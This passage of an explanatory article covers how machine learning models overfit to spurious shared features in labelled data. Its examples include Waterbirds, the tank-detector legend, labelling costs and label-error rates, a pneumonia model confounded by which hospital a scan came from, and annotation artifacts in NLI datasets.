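# Overfitting to unnoticed shared features in labelled training examples

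## What overfitting to a shared feature is

Overfitting to a shared feature occurs when a machine learning model learns a property that its training examples happen to have in common, instead of the property it was meant to learn from their labels. The model then does well on more data of the same kind but badly on other data. A common example is a program that tells cows from camels. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels in deserts, so the program can sort most such pictures by the colour of the ground, but it will then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Researchers also call the problem shortcut learning, spurious correlation, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) traces the last name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the facial expressions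 of its questioners.

### Learning from labelled examples

A labelled example is an input paired with the answer the model should learn to give, such as a photograph with the word "cow". CIFAR-10, a widely used practice dataset, holds 60,000 small images, each with one of ten labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which a shopper at the Groningen market has tasted some mangoes before and wants to predict from colour and softness whether a new one is good. Each tasted mango is a labelled example. A classifier here is any rule that assigns "good" or "not good" to every combination of colour and softness, such as a rule that draws a straight line between the combinations and labels those on one side "good".

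Training selects one rule from a large family. For a neural network, the family consists of every function the network can compute under some setting of its internal numbers, the weights. A loss function attaches a penalty to each answer, in the simplest version 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training then adjusts the weights, step by step, so as to lower the average penalty over the n training examples:

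average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(x) is the model's answer to the input x, y is the label, and ℓ is the penalty. This procedure is ordinary training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation. The formula doesn't constrain how the model arrives at its answer, so the model can use any property of the input that lowers the average penalty.

Developers care about a model's error on inputs that nobody has labelled yet, but they cannot compute it because that would take an endless supply of labelled data. They estimate it by splitting the data they have into three parts. They train the model on the first part and use the second, the validation set, to choose between candidate models and settings. They don't use the third, the test set, until the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the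 "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, bases its theory on the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and acknowledges that without this assumption, or a weaker one, no conclusions about new data follow. A developer who splits one collection at random makes the assumption true of the test set, but the split gives no information about whether it holds where the model will be used.

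### Memorising and taking shortcuts

The same chapter describes two students preparing for an exam from past papers. Ellie memorises every answer. Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% right. Ellie does better if the exam reuses old questions, but she may be lost if the questions are new, while Irene may still get 90%. Ellie's failure is overfitting in the textbook sense, where a model fits accidental details of the individual training examples. A held-out test, which uses unseen examples from the same source, reveals this kind of overfitting.

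In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which the networks could fit only by memorising them. A version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten labels would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% in training, but got 85.75% of the test images right. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned anything that applies to new images. It is still unsettled why large networks so often do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the popular explanation, a built-in preference for simple solutions, lacks a theorem connecting this kind of simplicity with such success.

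A third student notices that the longest answer in the past papers is usually the correct one. This pattern is real and will also hold on this year's paper if the same examiner wrote it, but not if a new examiner did. A model that learns such a pattern passes the held-out test and fails only on a shifted test, meaning data where the feature no longer goes with the label as it did in training.

Researchers disagree over whether to call this overfitting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word for rules that fail on the held-out test and calls rules that fail later "shortcuts". Others use the word more broadly. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reports that researchers typically say a model has overfit when it relies on correlations that do not hold at test time, and Hardt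 writes of researchers who overfit to benchmarks by building models that exploit artifacts in the data. In this broader sense, overfitting means fitting properties of the training sample that do not hold where the model will be used, which covers both the memoriser and the student with the longest-answer rule. The distinction still matters in practice because the usual check, the held-out test, catches only the memoriser.

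### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets, and illustrate them with a toy task in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture has a white pixel (moons have white pixels too). The second set contains the rules that fit the training data, some of which fail on held-out data. The third contains the rules that also pass the held-out test, including shortcuts. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which also passes a shifted test.

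Their experiment shows how small the difference is between the last two sets. The training data were 4,000 pictures, half showing a star and half a moon. Stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain network with three fully connected layers reached 100% accuracy in training. When the experimenters scattered the shapes over the whole canvas, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because it had learned to classify by location.

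A person would have sorted the pictures by shape, but nothing in the 4,000 examples favours shape over location, so the network could not have learned which rule its makers intended, however carefully it was fitted. Its architecture determined which rule it used. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position and then averages over positions, scored 100% on both sets of pictures because its design keeps it from using location. That score does not establish that it used shape, because the moons were still smaller than the stars in the second set and a rule based on counting pixels would have done just as well. Only a further test with varied sizes could rule that out.

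### Core features and shared features

A core feature is a property of the input that the label is meant to depend on, which in the toy task is the shape. A shared feature is a property common to many training examples with the same label that the label is not meant to depend on, such as location. Researchers mostly call this a "spurious feature". In Steinmann and colleagues' formal definition, some subset of the input features is relevant to solving the task as intended, and a correlation between any other input feature and the target is spurious. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation, so a feature that matches the label in every example can still be spurious.

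Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of shared features, using the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a perfectly random sample of bird photographs would link watery backgrounds to the label "waterbird". They call such links world-induced. If all the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature and none of the landbird pictures did, that link would be sampling-induced, because it would result from how the data was gathered. Better sampling would remove the link to the signature but not the link to watery backgrounds.

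Waterbirds do live on water, so only the task makes the water in the pictures "spurious". Someone sorting the same photographs by habitat, possibly with the same labels, would treat the background as the core feature and the bird as the distraction. Bell and Wang read 287 papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious" and found this dependence on purpose throughout the field. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, but only 12 of the papers used a causal definition. Far more objected that a correlation fails to generalise (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104), while 80 objected that it does harm and 53 that a human would not use it; a paper could count more than once. A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards and not by another. Tides and moonlight both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, yet the brightness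 of the night would predict the tide fairly well.

Sorting core features from shared ones requires a statement of what the model is for, because inspecting the examples isn't enough. Nor is it enough to require that a feature generalise. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds under every conceivable distribution of data, so this requirement is meaningless until somebody specifies which distributions the feature should generalise to. Their example of a hidden choice is a picture from ImageNet, a large image collection, that is labelled "tench" and shows a person holding up a fish. The person counts as irrelevant because the permitted labels include "tench" but not "angler".

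### A thousand examples, fifty exceptions

For example, a training set might have 1,000 labelled examples, 500 labelled +1 and 500 labelled −1, and a shared feature that is also either +1 or −1. The feature matches the label in 950 examples and differs from it in 50. In the bird pictures, this would mean 950 birds on the expected background and 50 on the wrong one.

Each combination of label and shared feature forms a group. If the exceptions are split evenly between the two labels, there are two majority groups of 475 examples each, which follow the pattern, and two minority groups of 25 each, which break it. Suppose that the core feature always matches the label, and that the shared feature matches it only half the time in the shifted test. Four rules then score as follows.

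| Rule | Training examples | Held-out test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the core feature | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use the shared feature | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Use the shared feature, memorise the 50 exceptions | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| Memorise all 1,000, guess on anything new | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Unlike the stars and moons, these data include fifty counterexamples to the shortcut. A model with enough capacity can memorise each one. It then matches the core rule's perfect training score but scores five points lower than the rule on held-out data, a gap that a developer might easily blame on blurry pictures or careless labels.

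Something close to this happens in practice. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) simulated 3,000 examples, 90% of which followed the pattern, and gave the rare groups extra weight in training. Their large models still used the shared feature and memorised the exceptions, so they showed both forms of overfitting. Models trained on real pictures rely on the shared feature less completely. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on separate backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training examples show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted the training set perfectly and got 97.3% of the test pictures right on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

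### The tank detector

Long before these datasets existed, teachers of machine learning made the same point with a story about tanks. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, told in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had held back. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of learning to spot tanks.

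The tank incident probably never happened. The essayist Gwern, who gathered many tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found no primary source for any of them. Citations lead only to recent retellings, often one that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992. The versions also differ in their details. The tanks are in the sun in Dreyfus's version and under cloud in Yudkowsky's, while Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, blamed the way the film was developed. The date ranges from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. Some versions describe a different fault, in which the network fails on ordinary held-out photographs. Gwern classes this as overfitting and distinguishes it from dataset bias.

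In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their group had also studied a preprocessing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have made the weather hard to learn. The legend probably began with a remark from the audience at a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky about a meeting in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, where a speaker presented a network that detected tanks. Fredkin had stood up and suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern supposes that the talk was about Kanal's project and that retelling turned Fredkin's suggestion into a finding. This reconstruction relies on one man's memory, but it explains why the story includes a finding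 with no laboratory behind it.

Gwern thinks people should stop telling the legend and use real cases instead. In one, Thomas Dietterich's project photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and the classifier relied on the bubbles instead of the insects. Gwern also thinks that the legend exaggerates the danger, and that badly chosen objectives deserve more worry than biased data. Modern image networks are usually trained first on huge, varied collections, and developers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures. Models moved to a new dataset tend to lose some accuracy but don't fail completely. In one older comparison, a car classifier's accuracy dropped from 57% to 36%.

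This argument is persuasive for brightness but weaker for other features. The network that made errors on Waterbirds because of the backgrounds was also a fine-tuned convolutional network, meaning it had already been trained before its makers trained it further on the birds. However, Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with a deliberately strong pattern, so the result shows that such a network can fail in this way, but not how often this happens.

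## Why labelling a large dataset is costly

If only 50 of a developer's 1,000 examples break a misleading pattern, the developer can try to collect more exceptions, but must pay people to label them. Labelling is expensive enough that developers look for ways to save money, and several of the common ones make a shared feature harder to notice or correct.

### What goes into the price

*Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) divides the cost into the working time of three groups. Researchers decide what the dataset should contain, designers build the interface and the procedure, and annotators label the examples. Annotators need more time when there are more examples or when each label is more detailed.

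To build COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, Lin, Maire and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014). The workers spent about 20,000 hours marking which of 91 categories appeared in each image, another 10,000 hours marking every object of those categories, and about 55,000 hours tracing outlines, at more than 22 hours per thousand objects. The total of 85,000 hours, which excludes checking, is more than forty years of full-time work. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) converts these hours into seconds per object and adds an estimate for drawing a box.

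| Label for one object | Seconds of work |
|---|---|
| Category | 28.8 |
| Category and position | 43.2 |
| Category, position and a box around the object | 50.2 |
| Category, position and an exact outline | 122.4 |

The first two figures include repeated work, because eight people looked at each image. Lin and colleagues saved time by sorting the 91 categories into 11 broader groups, so a worker who saw no animals never had to look for cats or dogs. Only one worker traced each outline, but that worker first had to pass a training task, which about one in three did. Three to five others then judged each outline, and poor ones were redone.

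Simple category labels are cheaper because a worker can go through many images at once. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) re-annotated ImageNet images using Mechanical Turk workers, who saw 48 candidate images per page and ten pages per task. Amazon's 20% fee was $4,060.80, which implies that the workers were paid about $20,300.

Annotators also need written guidelines, and somebody has to settle the cases that the guidelines leave open. If a table hides a person's legs, for example, a box around the person could include or exclude them. ImageNet's makers told workers to box only the visible parts, because people disagree about where the hidden parts end. RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as "letter" and "memo", came out in 2015 without definitions of its categories. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had to write their own criteria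 before they could say which labels were wrong, and then reviewed every page.

### Labels from experts

Some labels require a doctor or a lawyer. On December 4, 2026, the typical advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. If a doctor needed two minutes per scan, each label would cost between $0.80 and $10 at these rates, and three opinions on the same scan would cost up to $30. Some researchers give medical images to non-experts instead. In *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019), 55% of the reviewed papers used commercial marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk.

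AI laboratories now buy far more elaborate examples for their language models. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; in Chinese, "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them") describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other people then reviewed it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised hourly rates for such work of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

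Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said that one training task, which includes an instruction and a way to grade the result, costs $200 to $2,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. One founder said that managing experts and controlling quality was harder than finding the experts. Poor tasks also waste computing. By one estimate, a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on.

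Mercor alone pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). No good statistics exist for the whole industry, but *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates of over $10 billion for 2025. It is unclear how this compares with the cost of computing. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* argues that human data costs more than computing in the later stages of training. Barber and Denain find that spending on training environments is small compared with spending on computing. However, they compare a reported plan by Anthropic to spend $1 billion on these environments with all of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026, about $19 billion, which covers much more than training finished models.

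### Majority voting

Annotators make mistakes, so developers often buy several labels for each item and keep the most common one. Suppose that three annotators are each right 90% of the time and that their errors are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

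Taking the majority label from three annotators instead of using one annotator's label reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but triples the price. Using five annotators reduces the error rate to 0.9%, so the two extra labels per example remove only another 1.9 percentage points.

ImageNet's makers therefore paid for more votes only where they needed them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how they had at least ten people vote on a first sample of images from each category to find out how much agreement that category required. Five votes might be needed to settle whether a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer to settle whether it showed a cat. For boxes drawn around objects, instead of using votes, they had one worker draw each box and a second check it, because checking a box takes much less time than drawing another.

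The 97.2% figure assumes that annotators err independently. Suppose instead that 5% of the images mislead every annotator, and that errors on the rest are independent. If each annotator is still right 90% of the time overall, their accuracy on the other images must be 94.7%. The majority of three is then right on 99.2% of those images and on none of the misleading ones, or 94.2% of the time in total. Adding annotators could not raise this above 95%. Because the annotators would all agree on the misleading images, a developer who looked for disagreement would not find these errors.

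A shared feature can cause this kind of error. If a bird is too blurred to identify, every annotator may call it a waterbird because it is over water. If it is actually a landbird, their unanimous vote makes a counterexample to the pattern look like another example of it.

Errors in real datasets tend to follow patterns. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had workers examine suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets and concluded that most errors were systematic, not random. Five workers judged each item, and even when all five agreed on a correction, the new label was occasionally wrong.

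### How many labels are wrong

ImageNet's makers checked 1,500 of their test images and found five errors, an accuracy of 99.7%. Later audits found many more errors in ImageNet's validation set, a separate set of 50,000 images that researchers commonly use for testing.

Northcutt and colleagues first had a model estimate the probability of each possible label for examples it had not been trained on. They automatically flagged examples where its estimates favoured a different label from the given one. They counted a flagged label as wrong if fewer than three of five workers supported it. In ImageNet, they flagged 5,440 images, and the workers rejected the labels of 2,916. On average across the ten datasets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. This is a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

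*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used two human relabellings of ImageNet's whole validation set. In one, people drew a box around every noticeable object without starting from the old labels, and 11.1% of the old labels turned out to be wrong. In the other, people accepted or rejected labels proposed by a set of models, and the figure was 15.7%.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Source |
|---|---|---|
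| CIFAR-10, test images | at least 0.5% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| IMDB film reviews | at least 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon Reviews | about 3.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet, validation images | at least 5.8% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet, validation images | 11.1% or 15.7% | Guo |
| QuickDraw sketches | about 10.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| RVL-CDIP pages | about 10.5% | Larson and Leach |

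The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images, which implies that both reject the label for only about 6%. Much of the remaining difference must come from how each team asked the question and from images on which careful people disagree. The makers' figure of 0.3% is still far below all the others. They probably looked at each image with its proposed label in mind, which makes it easy to repeat an annotator's mistake.

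In RVL-CDIP, the rate of labelling errors ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, yet the best reported model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test pages are as badly labelled as the rest, the model must give the same wrong label on about nine in ten of the mislabelled pages. It could not do this if the errors were random. Some of this may be memorisation, because 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, but the model has probably also learned the annotators' regular mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet. On mislabelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did and the corrected labels less often, which raises their scores on a held-out test with the same errors.

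### Cheaper substitutes

Some labels are almost free because someone has already written them for another purpose. A developer can take a photograph's label from its caption, or a review's from its star rating, without paying annotators. But the existing text may leave out what the developer needs, as when a caption names the lake in a photograph and not the duck. Northcutt and colleagues found that datasets with more automated collection generally had more errors than carefully curated ones. The pages in RVL-CDIP come from an archive of lawsuits against tobacco companies, and the dataset's makers acknowledged from the start that some of the archive's tags were missing or wrong.

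Weak supervision replaces individual labels with hand-written rules. An expert might write that a caption containing "duck" or "gull" means a waterbird and one containing "sparrow" means a landbird. Each rule labels the examples it applies to and skips the others, and a program combines the labels, often by giving more weight to rules whose labels usually match those of the other rules. Writing a set of rules takes about as much work for a million examples as for a thousand. However, a bad rule repeats the same mistake wherever it applies, and two rules that depend on the same word will produce matching labels that are not independent evidence.

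Labelling by rule can remove the evidence against a shortcut, even when the rule is right for most examples. In the running example, a rule that sorted birds by their background would label 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly but mislabel all 50 exceptions. The background would then match the label in every example, so no training method could tell from those labels that anything was wrong.

Developers can also have a language model, or a model that takes both images and text, do the labelling. The model follows written guidelines much as an annotator would, and the developer pays for computing instead of working hours. Guo compared two such models with one human annotator on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. Without seeing the existing labels, the annotator judged 10% of those labels wrong, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 16%. The models marked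 only 4% as wrong and missed most of the errors. The test was small and used unusual images, and the annotator may have been mistaken too.

When one model labels a whole dataset, its weaknesses can affect every label, and asking it three times does not produce three independent votes. Training on text that a model wrote can also pass on that model's other traits. Paying people instead does not always avoid these problems. One researcher Barber and Denain interviewed wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just using language models themselves.

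Active learning reduces the number of items that human annotators have to label. The developer trains a model on a small labelled set, runs it on a large unlabelled one, and sends annotators the items on which the model is least certain. The model then trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. Northcutt and colleagues' filter gives a rough idea of how much work selection can save, although it chose labels to check instead of items to label. It reduced the number of ImageNet images to check from 50,000 to 5,440, and more than half of those had a wrong label.

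Whether active learning finds the exceptions to a shared feature depends on what the model has already learned. A model that has partly learned to recognise birds will be unsure about a duck in a forest, because the bird and the background suggest different answers. But if a model relies only on the background, it will be confident that the duck is a landbird, so the developer will never send the picture to an annotator.

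Selecting difficult items also brings in many that are unclear or mislabelled. Guo collected the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. In the first relabelling, 61% of them had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone looking for difficult examples would want. Difficult items therefore need more votes each, which uses up part of the saving from selecting them.

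### The cost of rare counterexamples

To have as many exceptions as examples that follow the pattern, the developer in the running example needs 900 more. If exceptions make up 5% of new pictures, as they do of the old ones, finding them takes about

900 ÷ 0.05 = 18,000

new labels, or twenty for every useful example. At half a minute per label this is 150 hours of work, and three votes per picture make it 450 hours. If the exceptions made up only 1% of new pictures, the developer would need 90,000 labels. The other 17,100 pictures in the batch follow the pattern, and adding them to the training set as well would bring the share of exceptions back to 5%. The developer therefore pays for many labels that don't help with this problem, although there are other ways of balancing a dataset.

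Label errors make the exceptions even harder to find. A picture of a sparrow in a forest follows the pattern, but if an annotator labels it "waterbird", it looks like an exception. If the developer uses three independent votes, with their error rate of 2.8%, about 479 of the 17,100 pictures that follow the pattern will receive a wrong label and look like exceptions. Of the 900 real exceptions, about 875 will receive the right label. More than a third of the apparent exceptions are then mistakes. With a single annotator who is right 90% of the time, the mistakes outnumber the real exceptions by about two to one. An error rate that hardly matters for the whole dataset can therefore leave many mistakes among the few examples that the developer was paying to find. Checking every apparent exception again helps, and in the three-vote case this means checking about 1,350 pictures instead of 18,000.

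A developer who knows what to look for can search more efficiently. Lin and colleagues wanted photographs of objects in varied surroundings and found many more by searching for pairs such as "dog + car" than by searching for "dog" alone. Somebody looking for waterbirds on land could search for "duck + forest" and would need far fewer than twenty labels per exception.

A developer has to know that the background matters to do this kind of search, or even to count the exceptions, because the ordinary labels record only the bird. To sort examples into groups, someone has to add a group label that records the background too. This second annotation has its own guidelines and errors, and it requires another 1,000 judgements for the original pictures and 18,000 for the new ones.

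Researchers cannot request group labels for a feature they have not noticed. Larson and Leach found identification codes from the lawsuits on 92% of RVL-CDIP pages, and showed that a classifier could sort pages into the 16 categories with 69% accuracy from features of the codes alone. The collection had been in use since 2015, but the earlier observation they cite dates from 2024, when other researchers noticed that document classifiers often relied on the codes but did not pursue it. Once Larson and Leach knew about the codes, they could build an automatic detector for them.

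## How a shared feature gets into the training examples

The identification codes on RVL-CDIP pages came from the archive that supplied the pages and have nothing to do with what makes a page a letter or a memo. Features like these can enter at any point before the dataset is finished. Some already occur with the label in the world. Others become linked to it through the equipment that recorded the examples, the choice of cases, the habits of annotators or the software that stored the files, and sometimes the input contains the label itself.

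### Things that occur together

Graffiti often appears in ImageNet's pictures of freight cars, much as water often appears in pictures of waterbirds. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on such pictures typically predict the label even when an image contains only the shared feature, so a model could mistake a wall covered in graffiti for a freight car.

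Camera settings also vary with the subject of a photograph, and collecting more photographs wouldn't remove this link. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million web images that still carried their camera settings and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand a long way from the players. Pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, the size of the lens opening.

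### A pneumonia detector and three hospitals

When a dataset comes from only a few places, the place an example comes from can predict its label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120 of them, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and the Indiana University network 3,807. The share of scans labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

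They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia on scans from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. For testing, they held back all the scans from a fifth of the patients at each hospital, so that recognising a patient from training could not improve a network's results. They used the Indiana scans only as an external test.

They measured performance by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen scan without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

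A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan does well by this measure. Of the scans with pneumonia at these two hospitals, 91.5% are from Mount Sinai. Of the scans without it, 79.9% are from NIH. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the scan with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it ties when both are from the same hospital:

0.915 × 0.799 + ½ × (0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799) ≈ 0.857

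Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test scans, where the proportions differ slightly. The networks, which did use the images, had the following AUCs.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled scans but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Within either hospital, it did about as well as a network trained there alone. It had a large advantage only when ranking scans from the two hospitals against each other, where information about which hospital a scan came from helps.

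These figures alone don't prove that the network used the hospital as a cue. The network trained only on Mount Sinai scans also did better on the pooled scans, although it could not have learned that pneumonia is rare at NIH. Part of the gain may come from real differences between the patients, since those at Mount Sinai were sixteen years older on average. The joint network also did better in Indiana than either of the others, so pooling the data did not make it worse overall.

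Zech and colleagues therefore varied only the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. The third column below, calculated from the prevalences, gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
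|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the hospitals grew, the networks did better on new scans from those hospitals and worse on scans from Indiana. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so it can't be explained by pneumonia being easier to see in Mount Sinai's scans. When prevalence was equal, and knowing the hospital no longer helped predict pneumonia, the networks scored almost the same on both sets of scans. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the improvement at the other hospitals, because Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia and the uncertainty ranges for its scores overlap.

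Another network, trained to identify the hospital a scan came from, was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test scans and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in each NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. However, a region's signal in such a network also draws on the surrounding parts of the image.

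### Two machines of the same model

Individual machines, like hospitals, can leave a recognisable pattern in their data. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four photoacoustic scanners of the same model. These scanners send laser pulses into the body and record the sound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light, which reveals blood and its oxygen content. One scanner had broken sensors and ring-shaped noise. In another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

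After correcting the images for these faults, they trained networks on calf scans from two of the devices. The scans were of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries. The networks identified the device with an AUC of 1.0, and with an AUC of 0.98 when given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

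Bender and colleagues then varied the correlation between device and disease in the training data. A network trained at a correlation of 0.5 did well on test data where the correlation was at least as strong, but did steadily worse as it weakened or reversed. Bias was already visible at 0.25. If half the people are ill and each device scans half of all the people, a correlation of 0.25 means that 62.5% of the people scanned on one device are ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. Such an imbalance could easily arise when two clinics pool their data. However, the two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so some of the difference between them may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

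A single machine can also cause this problem as it ages. If a clinic scans its healthy volunteers first and its patients later, a sensor that fails in between will mark only the patients' images, much as the bubbles marked Dietterich's insect images.

### Which cases enter the dataset

A scanner's signature can mislead a model only if the scanner correlates with the label, and that depends on which cases people collect. Zech and colleagues attribute the high rate of pneumonia at Mount Sinai partly to selection. Most of its X-rays were portable scans, which doctors order for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana scans were of outpatients. Labelling probably widened the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and Indiana, because the program that derived Mount Sinai's labels from written reports counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist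 had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

Selection also linked pneumonia to where a scan was taken within Mount Sinai. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of portable scans from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and a network told their scans apart without error in 6,254 test images.

In small datasets, chance alone can link a feature to a label. If a clinic randomly splits 40 people, half of them ill, evenly between two devices, the correlation between device and illness will be at least 0.25 in either direction about 11% of the time.

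### What annotators tend to write

Annotators can introduce a shared feature, especially when they write the examples as well as the labels. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences and classifies the second as necessarily true given the first (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or not true (contradiction). To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers gave crowd workers a first sentence and asked them to write a second sentence for each label.

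In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. Doing the task properly requires both sentences, but the classifier chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MultiNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

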